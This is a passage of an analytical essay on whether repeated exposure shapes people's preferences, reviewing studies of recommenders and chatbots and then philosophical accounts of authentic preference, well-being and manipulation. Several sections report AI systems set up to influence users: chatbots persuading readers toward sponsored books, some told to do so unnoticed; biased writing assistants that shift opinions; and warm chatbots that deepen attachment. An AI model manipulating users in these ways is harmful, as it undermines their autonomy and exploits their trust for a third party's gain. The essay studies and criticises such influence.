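| Assumption | Starting at 0.2 points per exposure | Starting at 0.03 points per exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 6.0 | 0.90 |
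| Rule of Curmei and colleagues | 2.6 | 0.78 |
| Curve that peaks at 12 exposures | 0.49 (0.88 at the peak) | 0.07 (0.13 at the peak) |

With the lower figure, the straight line gives a believable answer only because there are just thirty exposures. It would reach the top of the scale after 100.

The peaked curve is more realistic, but its result depends heavily on the peak's position. Moving the peak from 12 exposures to 20 raises the gain at 30 exposures from 0.49 to 1.3 points. Deezer's figure is also based on whether people kept listening to songs, which may not predict well how they rate the look of a smoke filter.

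### Predicting when a listener will tire of a song

Ex2Vec, the model that Deezer's researchers built, includes this kind of peak. It gives each listener and each song a position in an abstract space, where the distance between them represents something like how unfamiliar the song is to that listener. Playing the song reduces the distance, and the reduction fades with time:

distance = starting distance − λ × Σ (t − tⱼ + c)^(−1/2)

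Here t is the present time, tⱼ is the time of each earlier play, and λ controls how much each play matters. The constant c stops a very recent play from having an unlimited effect. Σ is the sum over all earlier plays. The distance can't go below zero. If time is in days and c is 1, a play counts as 1 when it has just happened, 0.5 after three days and 0.1 after 99 days.

Interest is highest at a medium distance. A song that starts far away should therefore become more interesting over the first plays and then tiresome, while one that starts close should become less interesting from the first play. A break increases the distance again, which should revive interest in an overplayed song but set back a listener who was only beginning to like a difficult one. Only the distance to the song itself changes, so liking one band doesn't reduce interest in another.

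Sguerra and colleagues tested whether the model could predict if a listener would play more than 80% of a track each time they heard it. They trained the model without the listener's history with the test songs. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to completed and uncompleted plays, was 64.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best simpler method, which predicts that a listener will do whatever they did last time, scored 59.9%.

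The improvement suggests that the curve captures something about how people return to songs. But as in Deezer's earlier study, listeners largely chose what to replay. Interest peaked highest among people who heard a song 39 to 50 times and fell from the start among those who heard it 5 to 16 times, but that pattern would also appear if people just kept playing the songs they liked.

The researchers suggest that a service could remove songs from a playlist once a listener has heard them too often, or keep recommending an unfamiliar song until she starts to like it. An accurate forecast of her listening isn't enough to show that repeated recommendations would create a liking, since the forecast may only identify songs she was going to like anyway.

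### Simulated film viewers

Testing recommendations on real people is slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models instead. In *SimUSER*, Bougie and Watanabe (2025) gave each simulated user a memory of earlier choices and a personality based on a real person's film ratings. In one experiment, a recommender showed 50 simulated users only action and horror films. The researchers collected ratings of 500 randomly chosen films after 5, 20 and 50 pages of recommendations. Ratings for action and horror tended to rise, particularly after 20 pages, while ratings for very different genres tended to fall.

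Bougie and Watanabe say this shows their system can reproduce the exposure effect, though they call for tests on other data. The experiment had no human participants, so it is not evidence that people would respond the same way. The paper also doesn't compare these ratings with those of simulated users who saw every genre.

The program's memory could also explain the result. It stores a written record of the simulated user's film choices and ratings, and later ratings draw on that record. If the record is full of favourable ratings for action films, it could lead the language model to produce more favourable ratings consistent with that record. The model's training text probably also included descriptions of the mere exposure effect.

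SimUSER did better at predicting how many pages people would visit. Across 55 real trials of food recommendations, its estimates were closer to the actual figures than those of two rival simulators. But a program that predicts browsing well may not predict how people's tastes will change. To test that, researchers would have to give real viewers the same one-sided recommendations as the simulated ones and see whether their ratings changed in the same way.

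### A month with a warm or cold chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested real people for long enough to observe liking and wanting separately. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. By adjusting a language model's internal activity, they made five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was very warm and encouraged a relationship with the user. They randomised which version people used and whether the conversations were about personal matters or British politics.

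After each conversation, people rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, and those of the cold versions rose by 0.19.

Measures of attachment, however, rose. People's sadness at the end of conversations grew by an average of 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster with warmer versions. At the end of the month, people who had used a warm version were also 5.8 points keener to seek AI companionship in future than those who had used a cold one. Kirk's team interpret this as people continuing to want the AI while liking it less. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, which may explain some of the increase.

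Individual responses varied around the average. About 45% of participants came to both like and want their chatbot more, while 23% came to want it more but like it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person would show the second pattern. Moderately warm versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment. A month of warm conversations had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

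The researchers randomised the versions, so the differences between warm and cold must come from how the chatbot responded socially. Repetition seems to have mattered too. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation, and a month later those who had used a warm version were not reliably keener on AI companionship than those who had used a cold one. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or twenty, and each session brought new replies and topics, so any effect of repetition can't be attributed to exposure alone.

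The cold versions came closest to showing a mere exposure effect, with ratings rising by 0.19 points per session, or about 3.6 points between the first session and the twentieth. But if familiarity alone were responsible, ratings of the warm versions should have risen too. Hedonic adaptation fits better, because it predicts that ratings will return to a baseline from above and from below. People may at first have compared their chatbot with others they knew, and later got used to it. Two-factor theory could also explain the result if a chatty companion becomes tedious sooner than a reserved one.

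The trial also gave half the participants a chatbot that could access their earlier conversations. They rated its memory at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 in the other half, but this access made no difference to how likeable or engaging they found the chatbot. Memory may matter more when a system uses it to choose what to show people, which this trial didn't test.

### Four weeks of ChatGPT

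*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured loneliness and dependence in 981 people who were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it. The extra use may not have caused either outcome, because participants chose how long to talk and lonely people may have talked for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show the overall effect of four weeks of use.

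The comparison between voice and text is better, though not perfect. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people who used the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower on a five-point dependence scale than those who used text. But they also talked for longer, 6.2 minutes a day versus 4.4. Adjusting for time removes any effect the voice had by encouraging longer conversations, and it can bias the rest of the comparison.

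Fang and colleagues told every group to talk to the chatbot daily, so the differences between voice and text concern the chatbot's manner and content. The trial didn't test repetition or measure whether people came to like the chatbot.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

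*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) also found that biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's views, in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be able to vote (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the shift (Neuroscience News, *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*).

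Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-written arguments did, so argument alone doesn't seem to explain the change. The researchers attribute it to people in effect writing the biased view themselves, which can lead them to adopt it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes in more detail how this might happen. People who write with AI spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more judging and developing the assistant's.

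Repetition may contribute to these results, because an assistant can suggest the same position several times in one sitting, and people tend to find repeated claims truer. But the results come from comparing types of help, not numbers of suggestions. They also concern opinions rather than liking.

### Sponsored books in a chat

Salvi's team tested commercial influence by asking 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five commercial language models.

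| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one |
| --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

If people had chosen at random, about 20% of their choices would have been sponsored books. Placing those books first in a chat made little difference compared with the search page, and the difference was not statistically significant. Active persuasion more than doubled the share, and only 22% of the people who faced it without a warning said they had noticed any bias.

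The chatbots praised sponsored books and matched them to the reader's interests. They also added caveats about the other books or described them briefly and flatly. These last two tactics best predicted success, but the researchers didn't assign tactics at random, so the chatbots may have used those two more with people who were easier to persuade.

Argument and selective description caused the effect in this experiment. It took place in a single session of about 11 minutes, so it can't show what repeated recommendations would do. Salvi and colleagues point out that repeated use could strengthen the influence or make people more suspicious, as repeated advertisements for unknown brands seem to do.

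It is also unclear how much people liked the books. When the researchers offered a dollar in exchange for the book, 30% to 39% of people kept it, with no reliable difference between conditions. Salvi's team take this as a sign that persuasion created real conviction. It suggests that persuaded people valued their choice about as much as others did, but most people in every group preferred the dollar. After people learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points among those who had faced persuasion.

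### Testing exposure on its own

None of these trials isolates mere exposure delivered by an AI system. Kirk's team came closest, but even their coldest chatbot answered questions and held a conversation.

A better test would use incidental details that an assistant has to supply, such as the oil in a recipe or the town in a language exercise. Researchers could invent several brands of oil and randomly decide how often each one appears in a person's recipes over two months, from zero to thirty times. The assistant would never praise or recommend a brand, and nobody would taste the oils, so neither argument nor flavour could explain a change in liking. They would rotate the brands between people, as Zajonc did with his Turkish words.

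At the end, participants would rate all the brands, including the ones they had never seen, and choose a bottle to take home. They would rate the brands again a month later to show whether any fall in liking was only satiation. The assistant could mention the brand in the same words every time for half the participants and vary the wording for the rest, to test whether variety delays boredom.

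## Arguments on whether preferences acquired by exposure are one's own and good to satisfy

If an assistant mentions one brand of oil thirty times and a user comes to like it, an experiment can establish what caused the liking but not whether anything is wrong with it. Philosophers ask whether such a preference is the person's own and whether satisfying it makes her life go better, and the answers can differ. A smoker may endorse his taste for cigarettes after careful thought, although they are killing him. Someone whom a stranger hypnotised into enjoying exercise may live longer as a result.

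Three people serve as test cases. A four-year-old refused spinach, tasted it a dozen times because her parents kept offering it, and now likes it. An office worker who used to take milk and sugar in her coffee now enjoys it black, and gets a headache when she skips coffee. A shopper has walked past the same shampoo poster for a year, and picks that brand over one that differs only in its logo.

### Standing behind a preference

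Harry Frankfurt's 1971 theory starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to act on that desire. For Frankfurt, a desire is fully a person's own if she wants it to move her to act. In his later work, he added that she must want this wholeheartedly.

The office worker is the easiest case. Her desire for coffee is her own if she is happy to be a coffee drinker, but not if she is trying to quit and gives in every morning. The child's case is harder because Frankfurt thought that very young children have no higher-order desires. Her liking for spinach therefore fails the test, but so does her liking for ice cream, so the test gives no reason to worry about repeated tasting in particular. The shopper has never thought about why she picks her shampoo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political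 Philosophy* (2003) points out that "identifying" with a desire can mean either acknowledging it or approving of it. The shopper would readily acknowledge her preference, but she may have no opinion on whether it is a good one to have.

A more serious objection is that repetition can produce the endorsement as well as the liking. Suppose the poster's slogan is that sensible people buy brands they know. Repeated claims tend to seem truer, so after a year the shopper may believe the slogan and approve of her preference because of it. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) discusses a similar example by Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and also wants to be rid of that disobedient desire. Frankfurt's kind of test favours the wish to be obedient, yet her reluctance to wash the dishes looks more like her own. The test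 also leads to an infinite regress if every endorsement must itself be endorsed.

Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively, with no remaining doubt. But someone thoroughly conditioned by others may have no doubts either. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman (1991) objects similarly to the idea that a desire is a person's own if it fits with her other desires, because manipulators could make someone's whole life coherent without making her desires her own.

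### The history of a preference

Christman's solution is to look at how the desire developed. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes his three conditions. The first is that the person did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she done so. The second is that nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance. The third is that her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

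The child certainly resisted the spinach, but she probably did not think about whether she was coming to like it. At twenty she is likely to be glad that her parents persisted. Whether she approves of having acquired the taste may therefore depend on when someone asks her. It seems fairer to ask the adult, because a four-year-old's refusal may not be even minimally rational.

The shopper might be annoyed to learn that a poster explains her choice, or she might not mind. The experiment with sponsored e-books was a crude version of this test. Only a few readers gave up their books after learning which ones were sponsored, though that may be because little was at stake.

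It is less clear whether repetition itself inhibits self-reflection, which would violate Christman's second condition. Claypool and colleagues found that repetition made people less critical of messages about things that mattered little to them. If the same is true of posters, seeing them repeatedly could make people less likely to scrutinize a minor preference, such as which shampoo they like.

Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* considers the problem that such tests seem to require more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Few coffee drinkers, for example, could tell how much of their liking for coffee comes from caffeine. Christman's test avoids part of the problem because it depends on what a person would think if she knew the history. He later replaced resistance with alienation, a condition examined in Quante's *Autonomous by default* (2012). On this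 version, a desire fails the test if, after reflecting on how she came to have it, the person would feel that it was foreign to her, which few people would feel about liking a logo.

*Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* (1995) describes a desire that almost anyone would say is not the person's own. A psychologist kidnaps Jack and conditions him to feel an urge to bark like a dog whenever he sees a necktie. Jill has the same urge, but she lives in a culture where mourners wear ties and people greet them by barking, and she wants to show respect. Jill's desire, unlike Jack's, is connected to something she values. A shopper who prefers a logo because she has seen it often resembles Jack in having no reason for her preference. But a child who comes to like spinach by tasting it repeatedly has no reason for liking the taste either. If a taste had to rest on reasons to be a person's own, hardly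 anyone's taste in food would qualify.

Mele's account, in his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, also depends on history. He imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann has become devoted to her work through years of her own choices. Beth has other interests until brainwashers, hired by her dean, give her Ann's values overnight. They now have the same desires and endorse them equally, so only their pasts can explain why Beth's devotion seems less her own. Mele says it seems so because the brainwashing bypassed her capacity to control her mental life, she did not arrange it, and she can't in practice get rid of the values it gave her.

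Repeated exposure also bypasses deliberation, at least in part, but its results are easier to undo. The office worker could give up coffee if she put up with a few days of headaches. The shopper could change brands tomorrow, though she might go on liking the logo. On Mele's account, their preferences are therefore much less troubling than Beth's, even though neither woman chose hers.

### Sour grapes and planned tastes

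The social theorist Jon Elster used the term adaptive preference formation for cases where people's preferences change to fit what they can get. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster thought this kind of change undermined autonomy. He contrasted it with character planning, in which someone who knows her options are limited deliberately learns to want what she can have.

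The difference between adaptation and planning is hard to state, because both change a person's desires to suit her options. Colburn finds three ways of drawing the line in Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) and rejects them all. The first is that only adaptation is a causal process, but planning has causes too. The second is that adaptation is unconscious, but hunger and sleepiness also arise without conscious planning, and nobody thinks they threaten autonomy. The third is that higher-order desires guide only the planner, but oppression may have produced those desires, as in Friedman's example.

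Colburn's own answer is that the fox's preference has a covert explanation, one that holds only while it stays hidden from the fox. If the fox realised that he thought the grapes sour only because he couldn't reach them, he could not go on thinking so for that reason. Colburn borrows another example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience leaves wanting some. Viewers who learned of the trick might still want ice cream, but they would need another reason for wanting it, or would regard the desire as an unwelcome craving.

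Repeated exposure fits neither of Elster's categories neatly. The fox thinks less of what he can't have, whereas exposure makes people think more of what they often meet. Elster associated such upgrading with character planning, but the shopper planned nothing. The office worker might have planned her change in taste, if she had decided to cut out sugar and drink her coffee black until she liked it. Colburn notes that even a covert method can be part of a plan a person chose openly. For example, the office worker could have asked her husband to add a little less milk each week without telling her when.

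Whether exposure is covert in Colburn's sense is partly an empirical question, because it depends on whether the liking survives when the person knows its cause. The child's liking almost certainly would survive, since hearing about the dozen tastings is unlikely to make spinach taste bad again. The evidence on logos and pictures is mixed. In one study, telling people that they had seen all the images before weakened the effect, but in another, students preferred logos they had seen before more strongly when they recognised them. No one in either study was told that repetition had caused their preference, which Colburn's test requires.

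### Pleasure and desire

Suppose that all three preferences belong to the people who have them. It still doesn't follow that satisfying them does anyone any good.

Hedonists hold that a life goes better the more pleasure and the less pain it contains. The origin of a pleasure doesn't matter to them, so the child gains if she enjoys her spinach more than she would have enjoyed what she'd otherwise have eaten. The office worker's coffee benefits her less than it appears to, because regular users like a caffeinated drink partly for relieving withdrawal. If the morning cup only relieves her irritability and returns her to the mood she would have been in without the habit, that relief adds nothing overall, although she may also enjoy the taste. The shopper gets a moment's pleasure from a logo.

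On a desire-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants. Mariqueo-Russell defends a version that counts all of a person's actual desires, however bizarre. In *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, Bruckner (2016) argues that satisfying even a desire to count blades of grass can contribute to well-being. If that is right, satisfying an ordinary liking for spinach or coffee can too, whatever caused the liking.

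Chris Heathwood's narrower version counts only things that a person wants for their own sake and believes she is getting. The shopper wants the brand mainly as a means to clean hair, so getting her favourite instead of its identical rival benefits her only if she also wants the logo for its own sake.

Hedonism and desire theories have different implications when liking and wanting diverge. In the month-long chatbot trial, some participants came to want their chatbot more but like it less. Giving them more conversations would satisfy a stronger desire but produce less pleasure. Heathwood has argued that a desire matters to well-being only if the person finds its object genuinely appealing, which would exclude a want that had become mere compulsion.

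Another difficulty is that exposure creates the desire as well as supplying the thing desired. Derek Parfit imagined an offer to inject you with an addictive drug. You would wake every morning with a strong desire for another injection, which you could always have but which would give you no pleasure. A theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that your life would go much better, but hardly anyone would accept the offer. Parfit suggested counting people's preferences about their lives as a whole instead. By that test, the office worker's coffee benefits her if she would choose a life with the habit over one without it.

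The child can't yet make such a choice, and her earlier desires are a poor guide. In an old joke, a man is glad he doesn't like spinach because, if he did, he would eat it, and he can't stand it. He mistakenly judges a life in which he likes spinach by his current dislike of it.

### Brandt's test and its use of repetition

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive or arise from a process he named "cognitive psychotherapy". In this process, a person goes over the relevant information repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time, without rewards, praise or the influence of anyone's prestige. Murphy (1999) quotes Brandt's view that something belongs to a person's welfare only if "that person would want it if he were fully rational". Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses an example in which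 a Harvard professor with a job offer in Los Angeles should ask himself whether he would prefer the new job after going through this process.

The test works reasonably well for the child's original dislike. Brandt thought that some mistaken aversions come from generalising from an unusual case, as when someone bitten by one dog comes to fear all dogs. A child who rejects spinach because of one burnt serving has made the same mistake. The relevant fact is how spinach usually tastes, and she can learn that properly only by tasting it, so for her repeated exposure is much the same as repeated confrontation with the facts.

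This overlap makes the test unreliable for the shopper. To consider vividly that the two shampoos have the same ingredients, she has to picture the bottles. If she does this fifty times, she also exposes herself to the logo fifty times, at least in imagination. She may come to like it more or get sick of it, but neither change would show how well her preference survives thinking about the facts.

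*Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues that Brandt confuses conditioning with reasoning, and that his test identifies psychologically healthy desires rather than rational ones. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, asks why Brandt allows repetition when he excludes relaxation and rewards. A person doesn't need to hear a fact fifty times to appreciate it, so repetition looks like another way of changing desires without giving reasons.

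A defender of Brandt could borrow a laboratory method and have the shopper go over relevant facts about the two bottles and, on another occasion, equally vivid but irrelevant ones, such as where the factories are. Only the difference between the two effects on her preference would count. This would cancel out the effect of repetition, but the test can't determine which facts are relevant, so someone would have to decide that first.

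Brandt accepted that his test also counts a liking as rational if someone learned it so firmly in childhood that nothing can extinguish it. Sennett objects that the test would then count an alcoholic's craving as rational if no facts could shift it. He suggests a third category, neither rational nor irrational, for desires that facts neither strengthen nor weaken. Most tastes in food probably belong in this category.

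### Authentic happiness and objective goods

L. W. Sumner's theory makes ownership part of well-being. He holds that people are well off if they are satisfied with their lives and their satisfaction is informed and autonomous. Information matters if it would change how a person feels about her life. If the office worker learned how much of her pleasure came from relieving withdrawal and felt no differently, her enjoyment would still count fully toward her well-being. The shopper's preference matters little in this theory because satisfaction with life doesn't depend on a shampoo logo. Sumner's conditions matter more for someone who is content with a narrow life because she has never known any other.

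On an objective-list theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Typical lists include health, knowledge and friendship. Eating spinach is then good for the child even if she hates it, and liking it is useful mainly because it gets her to eat it. Coffee is good for the office worker if it brings her company, and perhaps not otherwise. Liking a logo is not on any of these lists.

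Some philosophers combine the two approaches and hold that a person benefits most when she enjoys something worthwhile. On this view, repeated exposure matters more, because it can lead someone to enjoy a worthwhile thing she otherwise wouldn't have. This gives a principled reason to favour the child's parents over the shampoo company, but it depends on a defensible account of what is worthwhile, which desire theorists doubt anyone can give.

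### Wants that producers create

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958), in *The Affluent Society*, argued that some wants have less claim on society's resources because of where they come from. Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith* quotes his view that a good case can be made for satisfying even wants with frivolous or immoral origins. He objected to production that creates the wants it then satisfies, which he called the dependence effect: "One cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants." His larger aim was to show that rich countries should spend less of their income on private goods and more on public services.

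Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agreed that people would not want most things if nobody made them. He thought that innate wants were probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest from others. But he rejected Galbraith's conclusion that learned wants are therefore unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before they existed, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen was not "original" with him. Schools deliberately teach children to like poetry, and even employ poets. If Galbraith's argument showed that the desire for shampoo was unimportant, it would show the same about the desire for literature.

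Hayek is right that an acquired want can be important, but a narrower version of Galbraith's point still holds. Suppose a shopper has ten wants, all satisfied, and an advertiser gives her an eleventh and sells her the product that satisfies it. She has gained if well-being depends on how many wants she satisfies, but if it depends on having none unsatisfied, she has only lost the price of the product. The important difference between acquired tastes is what they make available to the people who have them. Austen's readers are better off on either view if the novels give them pleasures or insights they would otherwise have missed, whereas the shampoo gives the shopper nothing that its rival wouldn't.

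Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what people want. He thought this impossible, because each firm's efforts compete with those of other firms and with the example of other consumers. Television advertising has only small effects on most brands' sales, which supports him. His reply is weaker where one party controls most of what a person encounters, as parents do with a small child's meals. Their influence has to be defended on the grounds that they are acting for the child's good.

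### Whether familiarity is evidence of quality

Hayek suggested that probably all aesthetic feelings are acquired tastes. If exposure explains much of what people like, their love of Monet may be no evidence that Monet is good. This debunking argument explains why people hold an opinion without assuming that the opinion is true. It arises naturally from Cutting's lecture-hall experiment, in which a few seconds' viewing shifted which Impressionist paintings students preferred.

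Whether the argument succeeds depends on whether exposure raises liking equally for good and bad work. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of people like a good painting at first sight and 50% like a bad one. Someone who thinks a painting equally likely to be good or bad, and then finds that she likes it, should raise her estimate that it is good to about 55%. If repeated viewing raises both figures to 80%, her liking is no evidence that the painting is good. But if it raises only the figure for good paintings to 80%, her liking is stronger evidence than it was at first sight, and her estimate should rise to about 62%. The disputed results for Kinkade matter because they bear on which of these cases is closer to the truth.

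Cutting himself does not accept the strong conclusion. Exposure is only one of six mechanisms in his account of how a canon forms and lasts. The others include early purchases by collectors, bequests to museums and publicity from art historians. He thinks exposure does more to keep a painting in the canon than to put it there.

Nanay thinks a better argument would start from exposure to kinds of work instead of single paintings. He notes that many influential film critics trained in the 1960s, when they saw a great deal of European modernist cinema. They now admire Abbas Kiarostami's films, which have similar compositions, more than the sitcom *How I Met Your Mother*. If shared exposure explains why the critics agree, we needn't assume that they all recognised the same quality. Agreement is one of the main arguments for realism about aesthetic value, the view that some works really are better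 than others. Realists ask why so many people rate Mozart above Barry Manilow if neither is better. Nanay can answer that most of these people grew up with similar music, and that Manilow's fans heard different music and aren't wrong.

Nanay claims to have weakened one argument for realism, not to have shown that realism is false. But the critics are a poor example of what exposure causes, because people who love Antonioni are more likely to become film critics and to watch a lot of his films. Streaming records have the same problem. Nanay also acknowledges that exposure to art is seldom "mere", because people usually encounter it in museums and books, where its presence implies that someone thinks it is good.

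The realist's best reply is that repeated viewing lets people notice what is there. Nanay cites an experiment with the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people can see as either animal. Seeing the drawing repeatedly made people like rabbits more, but only if they had seen it as a rabbit. The effect therefore depends on what viewers think they are looking at, which fits the idea that they were learning about its features but doesn't show that they were learning to recognise good features. The Swedish listeners came to like music over 28 hearings without finding it reliably less odd or less dull. This is some evidence that liking can grow without much discovery.

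The debunking argument is strongest for the shopper, because the two shampoos differ only in their logos and she has no difference in how well they wash to discover. That gives her no reason to stop liking the logo, since a taste doesn't have to be evidence of anything. But if she pays a dollar more for the bottle because she believes it cleans better, she is wrong, and learning about the poster should make her doubt that it is worth the extra money.

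## Arguments on whether scheduled exposure is manipulation

A shopper may grow fond of a shampoo logo because someone chose to keep a poster of it on her route for a year. Her fondness may do her no harm, but that person may still have manipulated her. Parents also schedule exposure when they serve spinach every third day. An AI assistant could schedule it much more precisely, because it can record how each user responded to the last mention of a brand.

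Repetition changes people's tastes without giving them reasons, but this alone doesn't make it manipulative. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) notes that dressing up for a date and showing graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body also influence people without giving them reasons, yet few people would call either manipulative. An account of manipulation has to explain how these cases differ from manipulative ones.

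### Reflection, secrecy and faulty states of mind

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines an action as manipulative if it fails to "sufficiently engage" people's capacity to think a choice over. A poster that shows only a shampoo brand's logo barely engages this capacity. But choosing between two shampoos that differ only in their logos doesn't need much thought, so the poster may still engage it sufficiently. A year of posters advertising expensive loans would have to engage it more. Sunstein's own example, in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), is people who are manipulated into spending hours on social media.

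In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein instead describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". This definition works better for young children. A four-year-old has little capacity for reflection, so parents who put spinach on her plate without giving reasons aren't engaging it. They can still respect the capacity she has by letting her leave the spinach, and by giving her reasons when she is old enough to weigh them.

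Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Elsewhere they explain that an influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

A shopper can see a shampoo poster and knows that its owner wants to sell shampoo. She doesn't know that seeing it has changed her taste, and the experiments on awareness suggest that she would have trouble finding out. If an unnoticed effect is enough to make an influence covert, much of ordinary life is manipulative, including the poster. If the plan itself has to be secret, the poster is probably not manipulative, but an assistant that mentions a brand on a schedule may be. Someone who asks it for recipes can see each mention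 of a brand of oil, but not that a company has ordered thirty mentions over two months and spaced them to avoid boring her. To discover that, she would have to compare her recipes with other people's.

A common objection to this account is that some manipulation is obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, yet many people would still call the nagging manipulation. Nagging is repetitive, like repeated exposure, but it works because giving in makes it stop. A parent who pleads for one more bite at every meal is nagging, whereas one who serves the spinach and says nothing relies on the child coming to like it. A child who likes spinach still has a reason to eat it once the parent stops, but a nagged child does not.

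Robert Noggle's 1996 account defines manipulation by the influencer's aim, which is to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Anne Barnhill's 2014 version adds that the person must fall short in ways that are typically against their interests, or probably are in the circumstances.

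Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes Noggle's account as one centred on the influencer. On that account, two companies could put up identical posters and only one be guilty of manipulation. A company is trying to give shoppers a false belief if it hopes they will mistake a familiar name for a better shampoo, but not if it thinks its shampoo is the best and only wants people to remember the name. Some philosophers instead judge by whether the resulting state of mind really is faulty, which would make the verdict depend less on the company's sincerity.

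A mere liking doesn't clearly fall short of any ideal. If the shopper enjoys looking at one logo more than another and believes nothing false about the shampoo, she has made no obvious mistake. On Noggle's account, then, the poster is manipulative only if it also misleads her about quality or makes her pay too much attention to the brand. That seems right to me for the shampoo case, but it doesn't address the objection some people have to the scheduling itself, whatever it does to their beliefs.

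### Arrington, Crisp and the steak sauce

Philosophers were arguing about repetition long before anyone could automate it. In *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982), Arrington complains that he had seen a television advertisement for A-1 steak sauce so often that it put him off hamburgers. The repetition also made him remember the name. He tended to assume that anything advertised so much must be good, and he usually bought a bottle.

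Arrington concludes that advertising seldom violates autonomy, based on four tests. The person must accept the desire, which in Harry Frankfurt's sense means wanting to have it. The desire must be rational, meaning that it rests on information relevant to what she already wants. She must choose freely, meaning that she would have acted differently if she had known of a good reason to. Nobody else may control her, which Arrington defines as intending to bring about every condition needed for her to act.

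Arrington thinks buyers accept the desires behind most of their purchases, because they buy the same products again without regret. Someone who can't afford a sports car usually doesn't buy one, however often she has seen it advertised. Advertisers also rely on wishes that people already have, such as the wish to look young, so they influence buyers without controlling them. Arrington allows exceptions, such as his own desire for steak sauce, which he disowns.

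Crisp replies to each test in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (1987), which Vaidya reprints in *Advertising, Marketing, and the Consumer*. He lists repetition as a technique of persuasive advertising, alongside subliminal messages and suggestive images. He mainly argues that many people strongly desire not to be manipulated by others without their knowledge and for no good reason. Even a shopper who is happy to want the shampoo would therefore reject the way she came to want it. Her buying it again proves little, since she would also do that if the advertising had worked extremely well.

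Crisp's argument about control is stronger than Arrington's. He imagines an evil genius who makes a man dance a jig by using electrodes to exploit the man's existing desire for power. Arrington's test absurdly implies that the genius doesn't control the man, because he didn't create that desire. Crisp proposes instead that one person controls another by causing her to act for reasons she couldn't accept as good.

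Crisp's main argument is weaker, at least against repetition. The desire not to be manipulated counts against the shampoo poster only if the poster manipulates, which is the point in dispute. He also suggests that denying this desire may show how deeply a person has been manipulated. If so, it is hard to see what a contented shopper could say that would count in the advertiser's favour.

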